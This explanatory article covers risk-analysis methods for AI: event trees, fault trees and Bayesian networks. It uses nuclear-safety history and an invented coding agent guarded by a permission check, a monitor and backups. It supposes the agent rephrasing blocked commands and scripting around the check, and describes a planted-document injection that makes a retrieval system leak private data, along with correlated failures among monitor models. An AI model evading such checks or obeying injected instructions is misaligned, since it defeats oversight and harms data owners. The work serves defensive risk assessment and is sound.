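# Monte Carlo simulation, Bayesian networks and event trees in AI risk analysis

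## What quantitative risk analysis is and what the three methods do

Quantitative risk analysis estimates, in numbers, how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Engineers developed many of its methods for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear power plants, whose worst accidents were too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. Researchers who study advanced AI also have few past accidents to count, and have borrowed some of the same methods, including event trees, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation. An event tree is a branching diagram of what can follow from a first failure. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with a set of probabilities for each quantity and arrows from it to those that depend on it. Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random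 each time, to find the range of possible results.

### The definition of risk

Risk analysts have had trouble agreeing on what "risk" means. As Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled, the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define the word, and after four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author define it separately. Kaplan had by then offered a definition that many analysts still use. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer consists of a scenario *s* (one path of events from a source of danger to a harm), its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

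$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asks the same three questions and calls them the "risk triplet", according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate the risk of accidents by breaking them into steps and assigning probabilities to the steps.

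Suppose a company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs commands by itself, work on its servers. The agent issues a destructive command, such as one that deletes a customer database, 20 times a year. A permission check blocks commands that the agent has no authority to run, but it misses 10% of the destructive ones. A monitor then reads the commands that got through and halts those that look dangerous, but it misses 20% of the destructive ones. When a destructive command runs, engineers try to restore the data from a backup, which fails 5% of the time. The company and all four numbers are invented.

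The destructive command is the initiating event, which is the first failure in the scenario, and an analyst expresses it as a frequency. The permission check, the monitor and the backup are called barriers because they can stop the scenario from going further. Each path ends in an outcome called an end state. The worst one here is permanent loss of the data, and the milder ones are a blocked command, a halted command and a deletion that the engineers reverse.

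Kaplan and Garrick thought the simpler, common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because the product can be the same for a frequent small loss and a rare disaster. A loss of $1,000 every year and a loss of $1 million once in a thousand years both average $1,000 a year, but only the larger loss might bankrupt a company. Paté-Cornell (2025) pointed out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the average is also not enough for anyone who gives extra weight to extreme losses. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using a curve instead. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. The curve then shows the chance of losing $1,000 or more, or $1 million or more.

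### Capabilities and harms

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which they defined as a source of danger. Their example was the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it but a much greater risk for someone in a rowboat than for a passenger on a large liner. They expressed this symbolically as risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

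The distinction matters for AI because much of the published measurement concerns hazards. Developers report scores for how well an AI model can find software vulnerabilities or explain a laboratory procedure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model, the structure and numbers used to calculate a risk. The score doesn't measure who would misuse the capability, which targets they would choose or what defenses they would face. Two companies could run the same coding agent, which is able to delete a database, and one could face a far greater risk because it had never tested its backups.

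### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians have argued for two centuries over whether a probability is a fact about the world or a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick used a separate word for each idea. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as 20 destructive commands a year or 10% of commands missed. A probability is a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They defined its scale with an imaginary basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident of something as a person drawing one coupon blindfolded would be that its number is 632 or lower. This definition applies even to an event that can happen only once.

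On this view, probability depends on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, because he didn't know about the snake. They denied that this makes probability a matter of taste, since two rational people with exactly the same evidence should arrive at the same number. This is an ideal, because specialists seldom share all their evidence and can disagree about what it implies.

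Probability and frequency can be combined when the frequency is unknown. The company may suspect that its agent issues about 20 destructive commands a year, but it cannot rule out 10 or 40. It can then give a probability to each possible frequency, a format that Kaplan and Garrick called "probability of frequency".

Doing so separates two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell illustrated with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and only the next throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation from one occasion to the next that remains even when the probabilities are known. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more evidence. In the company's case, a true average of 20 commands a year could still produce 15 in one year and 26 in another, which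 is aleatory uncertainty. The monitor's miss rate is a source of epistemic uncertainty, because the company could test the monitor to find out whether it misses 20% or 40% of the commands.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance that two events both occur is the probability of one multiplied by the conditional probability of the other:

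$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The monitor's 20% miss rate is a conditional probability because it applies only to commands that have already got past the permission check. Those commands may be unusually hard to recognise, so testing the monitor on every kind of destructive command might have produced a lower miss rate. Multiplying by that lower rate would underestimate the probability of permanent loss. The error is largest when the barriers have a common cause of failure, which is one condition that makes several of them fail together. For example, both programs might rely on the same out-of-date list of dangerous commands.

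### Why nuclear engineers came to need probabilities

American reactor regulators did not use such calculations for their first two decades. They chose a fixed set of accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required designers to show that their plants could withstand them. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), traces how this approach came under strain. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC replied that such an accident was exceedingly unlikely. Experts it had polled put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year of operation, though the AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

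An attempt to do better in the mid-1960s produced two estimates, which the AEC's regulatory staff considered useless and the agency did not publish. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could establish only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year with 1,000 reactors. The second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgement, put the probability somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

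Until 1966, reactor experts had argued that reactors were safe because the containment building, a sealed shell around the reactor, would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside. That year, while reviewing plans for two large reactors, they recognised that a molten core might break through the shell. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that experts could then no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was improbable enough to accept. To make that argument, they had to estimate how probable a disaster was.

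In a dispute over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed, estimates differed by a factor of roughly 400 billion. The manufacturer, General Electric, put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put it at one in 1,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant who also arrived at about one in 1,000, had allowed for common causes of failure, such as a manufacturing defect shared by all the backup parts. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

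### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the project for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation from the AEC in 1975 and published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). According to its executive summary, the team had to estimate the risks rather than measure them because only about 50 commercial plants were running, and none had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity.

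Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out the sequences that could follow a burst pipe or another initiating event. It used fault trees, which Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the US missile programme, to find how likely each safety system was to fail. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. The team filled in the trees with failure rates for pumps, valves and other equipment, and calculated a core damage frequency, the expected number of damaged cores per reactor per year. For example, a frequency of one in 1,000 means one expected damaged core if 100 reactors run for ten years.

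The results surprised even Rasmussen. According to Wellock, the AEC had approved the full study because it expected the study to confirm the familiar one-in-a-million figure, but the 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000. Small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the large ruptures that regulators had planned for.

Few people outside the field would have learned this from the executive summary. Its most prominent pages compared nuclear accidents with everyday dangers. One table listed a person's chance of being killed in a given year as one in 5 billion for accidents at 100 reactors and one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, although the motor vehicle figure came from counting deaths and the reactor figure from a chain of estimates. The accompanying graphs gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of only five in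 either direction.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities Rasmussen's team had calculated were too high or too low. The team had probably given too little weight to common causes, which would make the estimates too low, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make them too high. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the team had greatly understated the margins of error. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the inability to quantify common causes, and they said the executive summary of Rasmussen's report described the report poorly.

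They nevertheless judged the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. The group also noted that no list of accident sequences can be mathematically complete. Kaplan and Garrick later answered this objection by adding an "other" category for every scenario that nobody has thought of. The analyst must then give that category a probability, which at least makes the gap explicit.

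On January 18, 1979, the commissioners accepted the review group's findings. In NRC (1979), they withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms, but could not use them as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Even so, Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, remembered a "chilling effect on the staff", according to an NRC history of the episode.

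Ten weeks later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this type of accident among the main contributors to core damage, as a review by the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted. An NRC inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin pointed out that the warning had come four years before the accident, and it called for more quantitative risk assessment. The NRC later asked every plant to search for its own weaknesses and strongly encouraged the use of PRA. In 1995 it adopted a formal policy of using PRA more widely.

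Three Mile Island restored the study's standing, but it supported only some of its findings. One accident can show that the analysts were right to worry about small leaks and confused operators, but checking their estimated frequency of one in 17,000 takes a much longer record of reactor operation. The commissioners had made nearly the same distinction in January, when they kept the study's comparisons but stopped relying on its estimate of total risk.

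### How the three methods divide the work

An event tree gives a risk model its structure. For the coding agent, it sets out each path from a destructive command to an end state, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. The tree becomes awkward when one hidden condition weakens several barriers at once, such as the outdated list that both the permission check and the monitor rely on. A Bayesian network can represent that condition explicitly, and the company can use it to revise its estimates when new test results arrive. Monte Carlo simulation is used when the input numbers are uncertain. If the monitor's miss rate could be anything from 10% to 40%, the analyst enters that range instead of 20% and gets a range of results. Analysts usually combine the methods because they have different weaknesses. Touzet and colleagues warned that the arrows in a Bayesian network are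 strong assumptions that are hard to verify, and that a simulation with poor input ranges gives poor results however many times it runs. They recommended starting with the scenarios, because an analyst has to decide what the steps are before estimating how one affects the probability of the next.

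## Event trees: from a first failure to its possible outcomes

An event tree starts with one initiating event and works forwards through everything that could stop it from doing harm. In a factory, the initiating event might be a broken machine. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, an online guide from the nonprofit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), gives examples for AI, including a hostile user "jailbreaking" a system (getting around its built-in refusals), fine-tuning that changes a system's behaviour, and a sudden jump in capabilities. Some initiating events suit a tree better than others. A company can count the destructive commands in its agent's logs, but a jump in capabilities has no obvious frequency, and people may disagree about whether one has happened.

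### Building and calculating the tree

The analyst lists the barriers in the order they act and splits the path at each one, usually into one branch for success and another for failure. The branches at a split must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. Where a path ends, the analyst labels its end state. Three barriers with two branches each could give eight paths, but the coding agent's tree has only four. Once the permission check has blocked a command, the monitor has nothing to inspect and the engineers have nothing to restore.

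The analyst calculates how often each end state occurs by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by every probability along the path. For the coding agent, the frequency of the initiating event is 20 commands a year, and the three barriers fail 10%, 20% and 5% of the time.

| Path | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The permission check blocks the command | 20 × 0.90 | 18 |
| The check misses it and the monitor halts it | 20 × 0.10 × 0.80 | 1.6 |
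| Both miss it and engineers restore the data | 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Both miss it and the backup fails | 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 | 0.02 |

The four frequencies add up to 20, so they account for every command. The company should expect an average of 0.02 permanent losses a year, or one every 50 years. If losses occur at random at this rate, the chance of at least one is about 2% in any given year and about 18% over ten years.

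Every probability in the tree is conditional on the path so far. Written out in full, the calculation for permanent loss is

$$f_{\text{loss}} = f_0 \times P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(B \mid C, M)$$

where *f*₀ is the 20 commands a year, *C* means that the permission check misses the command, *M* that the monitor misses it and *B* that the backup fails. The last term is easy to get wrong. The company might have found its 5% in routine drills, in which an engineer deletes a test file and then recovers it. A command that has slipped past both programs may be a stranger one, and it may have wiped some of the backups as well. If restoration failed for 25% of such commands, the company would lose data permanently once in ten years instead of once in 50, although nothing about the drills had changed.

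An analyst can multiply failure rates measured separately only if the barriers fail independently, and the tree itself gives no warning when they don't.

### A reactor that loses its cooling water

Reactor analysts faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments in it continue to decay. If a pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes, the emergency cooling system must replace the water or the core will melt.

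A simplified tree for this accident starts with the burst pipe. The analyst then considers whether the plant has electric power, whether emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and how the building holds up. If emergency cooling works, the core survives and the path ends. If it fails, the core melts. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* assumed that the building would always fail eventually after a meltdown, so the last split needs branches for the different ways and times it could fail. If molten fuel melted through the concrete floor, the soil would trap most of the fuel's radioactivity.

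The question about power comes early because the pumps need electricity. Suppose that power and emergency cooling each fail once in 1,000 demands. The probability of losing both is at least one in 1,000, because a power failure always stops the pumps. Multiplying the two probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would give only one in a million. When one system depended on another, Rasmussen's team set its failure probability to 1 on the branch where the other had failed, and found that this often raised the estimated probability of an accident considerably.

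The team also had to justify the multiplications it kept. To estimate harm to the public, it multiplied the probability of a release by the probabilities of particular weather conditions and downwind population sizes. It acknowledged that violent weather might cause an accident, which would make the release and the weather dependent. But such weather would also dilute the radioactivity quickly, and the team judged that the two effects would roughly cancel out. Anyone who multiplies probabilities along a path needs an argument of this kind for each step, whether or not it is written down.

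### Fault trees: where a branch probability can come from

A company that has rarely had to restore a database cannot count how often its backups fail. It can calculate a figure by working backwards with a fault tree. The failure at the top is the top event, and beneath it the analyst places the conditions that could produce it, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the conditions below it must occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For an AND gate with two conditions, *A* and *B*, the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities as in the event tree, or simply *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*) if the conditions are independent. For an OR gate, the formula is

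$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both occur, and analysts often drop it when the probabilities are small.

For the coding agent, the top event is that engineers cannot restore the data. Suppose this happens if either the restoration procedure fails, which has a probability of 3%, or both copies of the data are unusable. An OR gate joins these two causes. The company keeps a nightly copy on its own servers, with a 20% chance of being unusable, and another off site, with a 10% chance. If the copies fail independently, the AND gate joining them gives 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. The OR gate then gives 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.0006, or 4.94%, which rounds to the 5% in the event tree.

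The analyst can find a fault tree's minimal cut sets before putting in any numbers. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures that causes the top event, and *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* treats the search for these sets as the qualitative part of the method. The backup has two, one containing only the failed procedure and the other containing both unusable copies. A cut set with a single member deserves attention first, because that one failure is enough to cause the top event. An expired password that locked the engineers out of both copies would be another single-member cut set, and the second copy would not protect against it.

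A fault tree can estimate the chance of failure at a branch of an event tree, and the event tree sets the conditions that the fault tree should assume. The NRC study drew its fault trees for specific accident conditions, often including the earlier failure of other systems. The company's 20% for the nightly copy should likewise describe the copy's condition just after a destructive command has run on the same servers, when the figure may be much higher than on an ordinary morning. The reactor analysts also found that maintenance and human error often contributed more to a system's failure than broken hardware did, so a fault tree that lists only faulty disks would probably leave out much of the risk.

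An analyst could keep dividing causes into smaller causes indefinitely. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advised in *Fault Tree Handbook* stopping at the component failures for which data are obtainable. This works for pumps and disks but is harder if the monitor is an AI model. The company can test how often the monitor misses a dangerous command, but it cannot look up failure rates for the parts of a neural network and combine them.

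### The PRA for AI framework

CARMA has adapted both kinds of tree for general-purpose AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure, with a spreadsheet workbook, for assessing the harm an AI system might do to society. They recognised that assessors can't divide such a system into components with known failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with each release or round of fine-tuning. They compared the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Because they couldn't be precise, they prioritised covering a wide range of dangers, even if they analysed each one in less detail.

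Assessors look for hazards by working through a list of the system's aspects, grouped into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as how to find security flaws. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet. Impact domains are the parts of life where harm would occur, such as people's privacy or public infrastructure. Each category is divided into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. CARMA provided only examples for the lower levels, so assessors have to add hazards specific to their own system.

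Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed and look for harms that become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues called this bottleneck analysis. For the coding agent, assessors might imagine much wider access to the company's servers with no increase in skill, and notice that the agent could then delete the off-site backup too. They also look separately for harms from incompetence and from competence. The agent might delete a database because it misread an instruction, or because it correctly worked out that deletion was the quickest way to finish its task. Ordinary accuracy tests are more likely to catch the misreading. In deeper assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together than apart.

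The assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that answers questions using a library of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system adds it to the library and later retrieves it during routine work, and the instructions lead it to send private data to an outsider. Event trees help assessors to work forwards along such a pathway, and fault trees help them to work backwards from the harm. Each step gets a conditional probability, as in this simplified version:

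$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the bottom one is for practically impossible events. Six severity bands start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. The published scales contain a few errors. No likelihood band covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, and the job-loss threshold for the fifth severity level is lower than the one for the fourth. A lookup table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

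The bands let assessors include dangers that a more precise method would have to omit. Two people who disagree about whether a probability is 2% or 4% may agree that it lies between 1% and 10%, and a written rationale for each estimate shows others where to disagree. The table can also rank a rare catastrophe above a likely minor harm. A chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of the worst harm scores 6, while a near-certainty of the mildest harm scores 4. This order is sensible because even at the bottom of its band the catastrophe amounts to five expected deaths.

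However, the score can hide large changes in risk. Suppose that losing the customer database would cost the coding agent's owner $20 million, which is in the mildest severity band. The 2% annual chance of permanent loss then scores 4. If the company switched off both the permission check and the monitor, all 20 destructive commands would run each year, the backup would fail for one of them on average, and the chance of at least one permanent loss in a year would rise to 63%. The score would still be 4, because at that severity the table gives the same level to every probability above 1%. A company that judged its safeguards only by the score would wrongly conclude that the permission check and the monitor did not reduce risk.

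Combining scenarios loses information too. The framework's report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a severe one. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harm, but the highest level among them is the same as for one scenario alone. The workbook counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a reader could see that there were ten. When a team still disagrees after comparing its reasons, it records the highest estimate. These rules are better suited to making sure a catastrophe isn't overlooked than to deciding which safeguard to buy.

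Wisakanto and colleagues conceded that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, that examples in the workbook may anchor their judgement, and that different teams may get different results. Reviewers from high-risk industries liked how the framework breaks scenarios into steps, which is evidence that it is useful but not that it is accurate. In 2025 the workbook was still an early test version, and CARMA had not yet published its planned case studies.

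### Where trees break down

In an ordinary event tree, each barrier either succeeds or fails once, in a fixed order, but real barriers can partly fail. The monitor might halt a command that has already deleted half the customer records, or the backup might restore everything except the last day's orders. An analyst can add branches for such cases, as the reactor analysts did for containment, but each new branch needs its own probability, and a loss that could be any size still has to fit into one of a few categories.

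Repeated attempts cause more trouble. If the monitor halts a command, the agent may rephrase it and try again. Suppose that it makes up to five attempts and that the monitor has a 20% chance of missing each one, regardless of what came before. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Permanent losses would then come about once in 15 years instead of once in 50. But if the monitor reliably recognises the same command in any wording, the figure stays at 20% despite the extra attempts. Tests on single commands cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so the company would have to test sequences of attempts.

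Event trees also handle feedback poorly because their paths never loop back. Engineers may tighten the agent's permissions after a near miss, or switch the monitor off after a quiet year with many false alarms. Either response changes the probabilities for later events, but the tree still has the old numbers. Vesely and colleagues warned that a changed design is a new system and needs a new analysis. For an AI agent that gets frequent updates, this could mean redrawing the tree several times a year.

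The most serious difficulty for AI risk is that an attacker or an AI system pursuing a task, unlike water in a burst pipe, can respond to a barrier by looking for a way around it. Suppose that for a tenth of the 18 commands blocked each year, the agent writes a script that does the same thing in a form the permission check doesn't recognise. That sends 1.8 more commands a year to the monitor, in addition to the 2 already reaching it. If the monitor and backup perform as before, permanent losses occur about once in 26 years. The permission check still blocks 90% of the original commands, so testing the check alone would not reveal the problem.

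An analyst can draw a branch for the script after thinking of it, but not for a workaround that nobody has imagined. Trees are still a common starting point for analyzing dangers of this kind, including in a loss-of-control analysis from June 2026.

### Dynamic event trees

Engineers developed dynamic event trees for accidents in which timing and earlier events change what can happen next. Instead of drawing a fixed diagram, the analyst runs a computer simulation that follows the system through time and branches whenever something could go more than one way, such as when rising pressure reaches the point at which a valve should open. Each branch continues from its own temperature, pressure and history, so the order of events can differ between branches and the probabilities can depend on what has already happened.

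The simulation of the coding agent could track which commands the agent has tried, what access it has and how many alerts the engineers have seen. After a blocked command, the agent might retry it, write a script, ask a person for permission or give up. A retry could send the agent back to the monitor with a different chance of success, and a run of alerts could make an engineer more likely to step in.

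The drawback is the number of paths. With four options at every step and no early endings, ten steps produce 4¹⁰, or more than a million paths, compared with four in the original tree. Analysts can merge paths that reach nearly the same condition and discard those whose probability falls below a cut-off. Discarding paths is risky when studying rare disasters. If the cut-off is one in a million and the program drops 50,000 paths just below it, their combined probability is close to 5%.

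A dynamic tree also needs a believable simulation. Nuclear engineers can calculate temperature and pressure from physical laws, but no comparable equations predict what a coding agent will do after a refusal. The company could run the real agent in a copy of its servers and record what it does, which might uncover workarounds that nobody had thought to include in the tree. But it would need a great many runs to observe the rare ones. The frequencies would also apply only to that version of the agent, and only if it behaved the same way on the real servers as in the copy.

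## Bayesian networks: failures with shared causes, and updating on evidence

A Bayesian network consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity and has a set of possible states, such as "missed" and "blocked" for the permission check. One of these quantities can be a hidden condition that weakens several barriers. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the parent's state directly affects the child's probabilities.

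Each node has a conditional probability table, with a row for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has one row, which holds its prior probabilities. To find the probability that all the nodes are in particular states at once, the analyst takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies the entries together:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

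Here *x*ᵢ is the state of node *i*. An analyst can always write a joint probability as a chain in which each event depends on all the earlier ones. The network is simpler because each node depends only on its parents. Once the analyst knows the parents' states, learning about nodes further back does not change the node's probability. Every missing arrow is therefore an assumption that may be wrong.

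The arrows cannot form a loop. Suppose *A* is "yes" exactly when *B* is "yes", while *B* is "yes" exactly when *A* is "no". Each table makes sense by itself, but no combination of states satisfies both. The formula therefore gives all four combinations a probability of zero, although their probabilities should add up to 1.

Feedback is therefore hard to represent in networks, as it is in event trees. The analyst can split a loop into time steps, with an arrow from this month's false alarms to next month's monitor settings, but each month adds more tables to fill in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models of AI risk are snapshots, with one attack and one fixed set of defences.

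### From event tree to network

An analyst can redraw an event tree as a network by turning each split into a node and adding arrows from the earlier splits that affect it. A final node represents the end state, and its table contains only zeros and ones because the branches taken determine the outcome. Bearfield and Marsh, in *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks*, did this for train derailments and argued that the network shows more clearly when one event affects a later one. In a tree, a reader has to work this out by comparing the probabilities on different branches. Marsh and Bearfield (2008), in *Generalizing event trees using Bayesian networks*, replaced separate trees for different places on a commuter railway with a single network.

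The conversion changes what some of the numbers mean. In the coding agent's tree, the monitor never receives a command the permission check has blocked. In the network, the monitor's node has a state for every command, so the analyst has to read that state as what the monitor would do if it received the command. The company can find this out by testing the monitor on all kinds of destructive command, including those the check would block.

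### A common cause

Suppose the company runs this test and finds that the monitor misses 20% of all destructive commands. In the event tree, 20% was the monitor's miss rate only for commands that had already got past the permission check. The two rates would be equal if the monitor and the permission check failed independently. But one command in ten arises in an unfamiliar context, such as a newly installed type of database, where both programs do much worse.

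| Context | Share of commands | Check misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| Familiar | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| All commands | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

In the network, the context is a parent of both the check and the monitor, and within each context the two programs fail independently. The analyst multiplies their miss rates in each row, then averages the products, weighting each by its row's share of commands. The check still misses 10% of commands overall and the monitor 20%, but both programs miss the same command 4.25% of the time instead of 2%. If the backup fails 5% of the time in both contexts, the company permanently loses data 20 × 0.0425 × 0.05 = 0.0425 times a year, or about once in 24 years instead of once in 50.

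The company could easily buy the wrong replacement for its monitor if it looked only at averages. Suppose one product catches everything in familiar contexts but misses 65% in unfamiliar ones, for an average of 6.5%, while another misses 15% everywhere. Both barriers would fail 3.6% of the time with the first product and 1.5% of the time with the second, even though the first has less than half the average miss rate. This is because the first product does better only in familiar contexts, where the permission check already blocks nearly everything.

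### Reasoning backwards

An analyst can also use the network to reason from an effect to its cause. If both programs have missed a command, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the context was unfamiliar:

$$P(U \mid C, M) = \frac{P(U)\,P(C \mid U)\,P(M \mid U)}{P(C, M)} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.55 \times 0.65}{0.0425} \approx 84\%$$

*U* means that the context is unfamiliar, *C* that the check missed the command, and *M* that the monitor missed it. The two misses raise the probability that the context is unfamiliar from 10% (the prior) to 84% (the posterior), so an engineer investigating the incident should look first for something new about the context.

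The analyst can also update one step at a time. If the permission check misses a command and the monitor has not yet checked it, the probability that the context is unfamiliar rises to 55%. The probability that the monitor will also miss the command is then 42.5%, more than twice its average miss rate. This conditional probability belongs at the second split of the event tree.

However, a different network would fit the same totals. The monitor might receive the check's verdict and raise fewer alarms about approved commands. A network with an arrow from the check to the monitor, and miss rates of 42.5% for approved commands and 17.5% for blocked ones, also gives a 4.25% chance that both fail. If the context is the cause, the company should train the monitor on unfamiliar databases, and if the verdict is the cause, it should hide the verdict from the monitor. The company cannot identify the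 cause by counting joint failures. It would have to change the context or the verdict in tests and see whether the monitor's miss rate changed.

An analyst may discover a missing common cause only by questioning an expert closely. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013; first published in 1987) describes building a network of about 30 nodes with a plant pathologist who diagnosed root damage in apple trees. The pathologist first treated cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as separate effects of the recorded winter weather. Further reflection showed that the two were related even for a given weather record. The network lacked a node for whether cold had actually damaged trees across the region, which nobody could observe directly.

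### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Many developers train language models on similar text with similar methods, which could be a shared cause of failure when one model checks another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option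 87% of the time on average.

These percentages describe which mistake AI models make once they are wrong. A monitor has only one way to miss a destructive command, so the company needs to know how often both barriers are wrong at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a standard formula for this:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \quad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

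The two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. For the company's barriers, the formula reduces to 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*. The 4.25% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. The worst possible result is 10%, which occurs when the monitor misses everything the check misses.

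Measured correlations have often been higher than 0.19. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, the company's two barriers would both fail 6.7% of the time, and it would lose data permanently about once every 15 years. All nine models were wrong on 51 out of 1,000 questions, whereas multiplying their error rates, as if their errors were independent, would predict about one in 25,000.

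Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for everyone, and Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, even where people disagreed. But the difficulty of the questions explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli also estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

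$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

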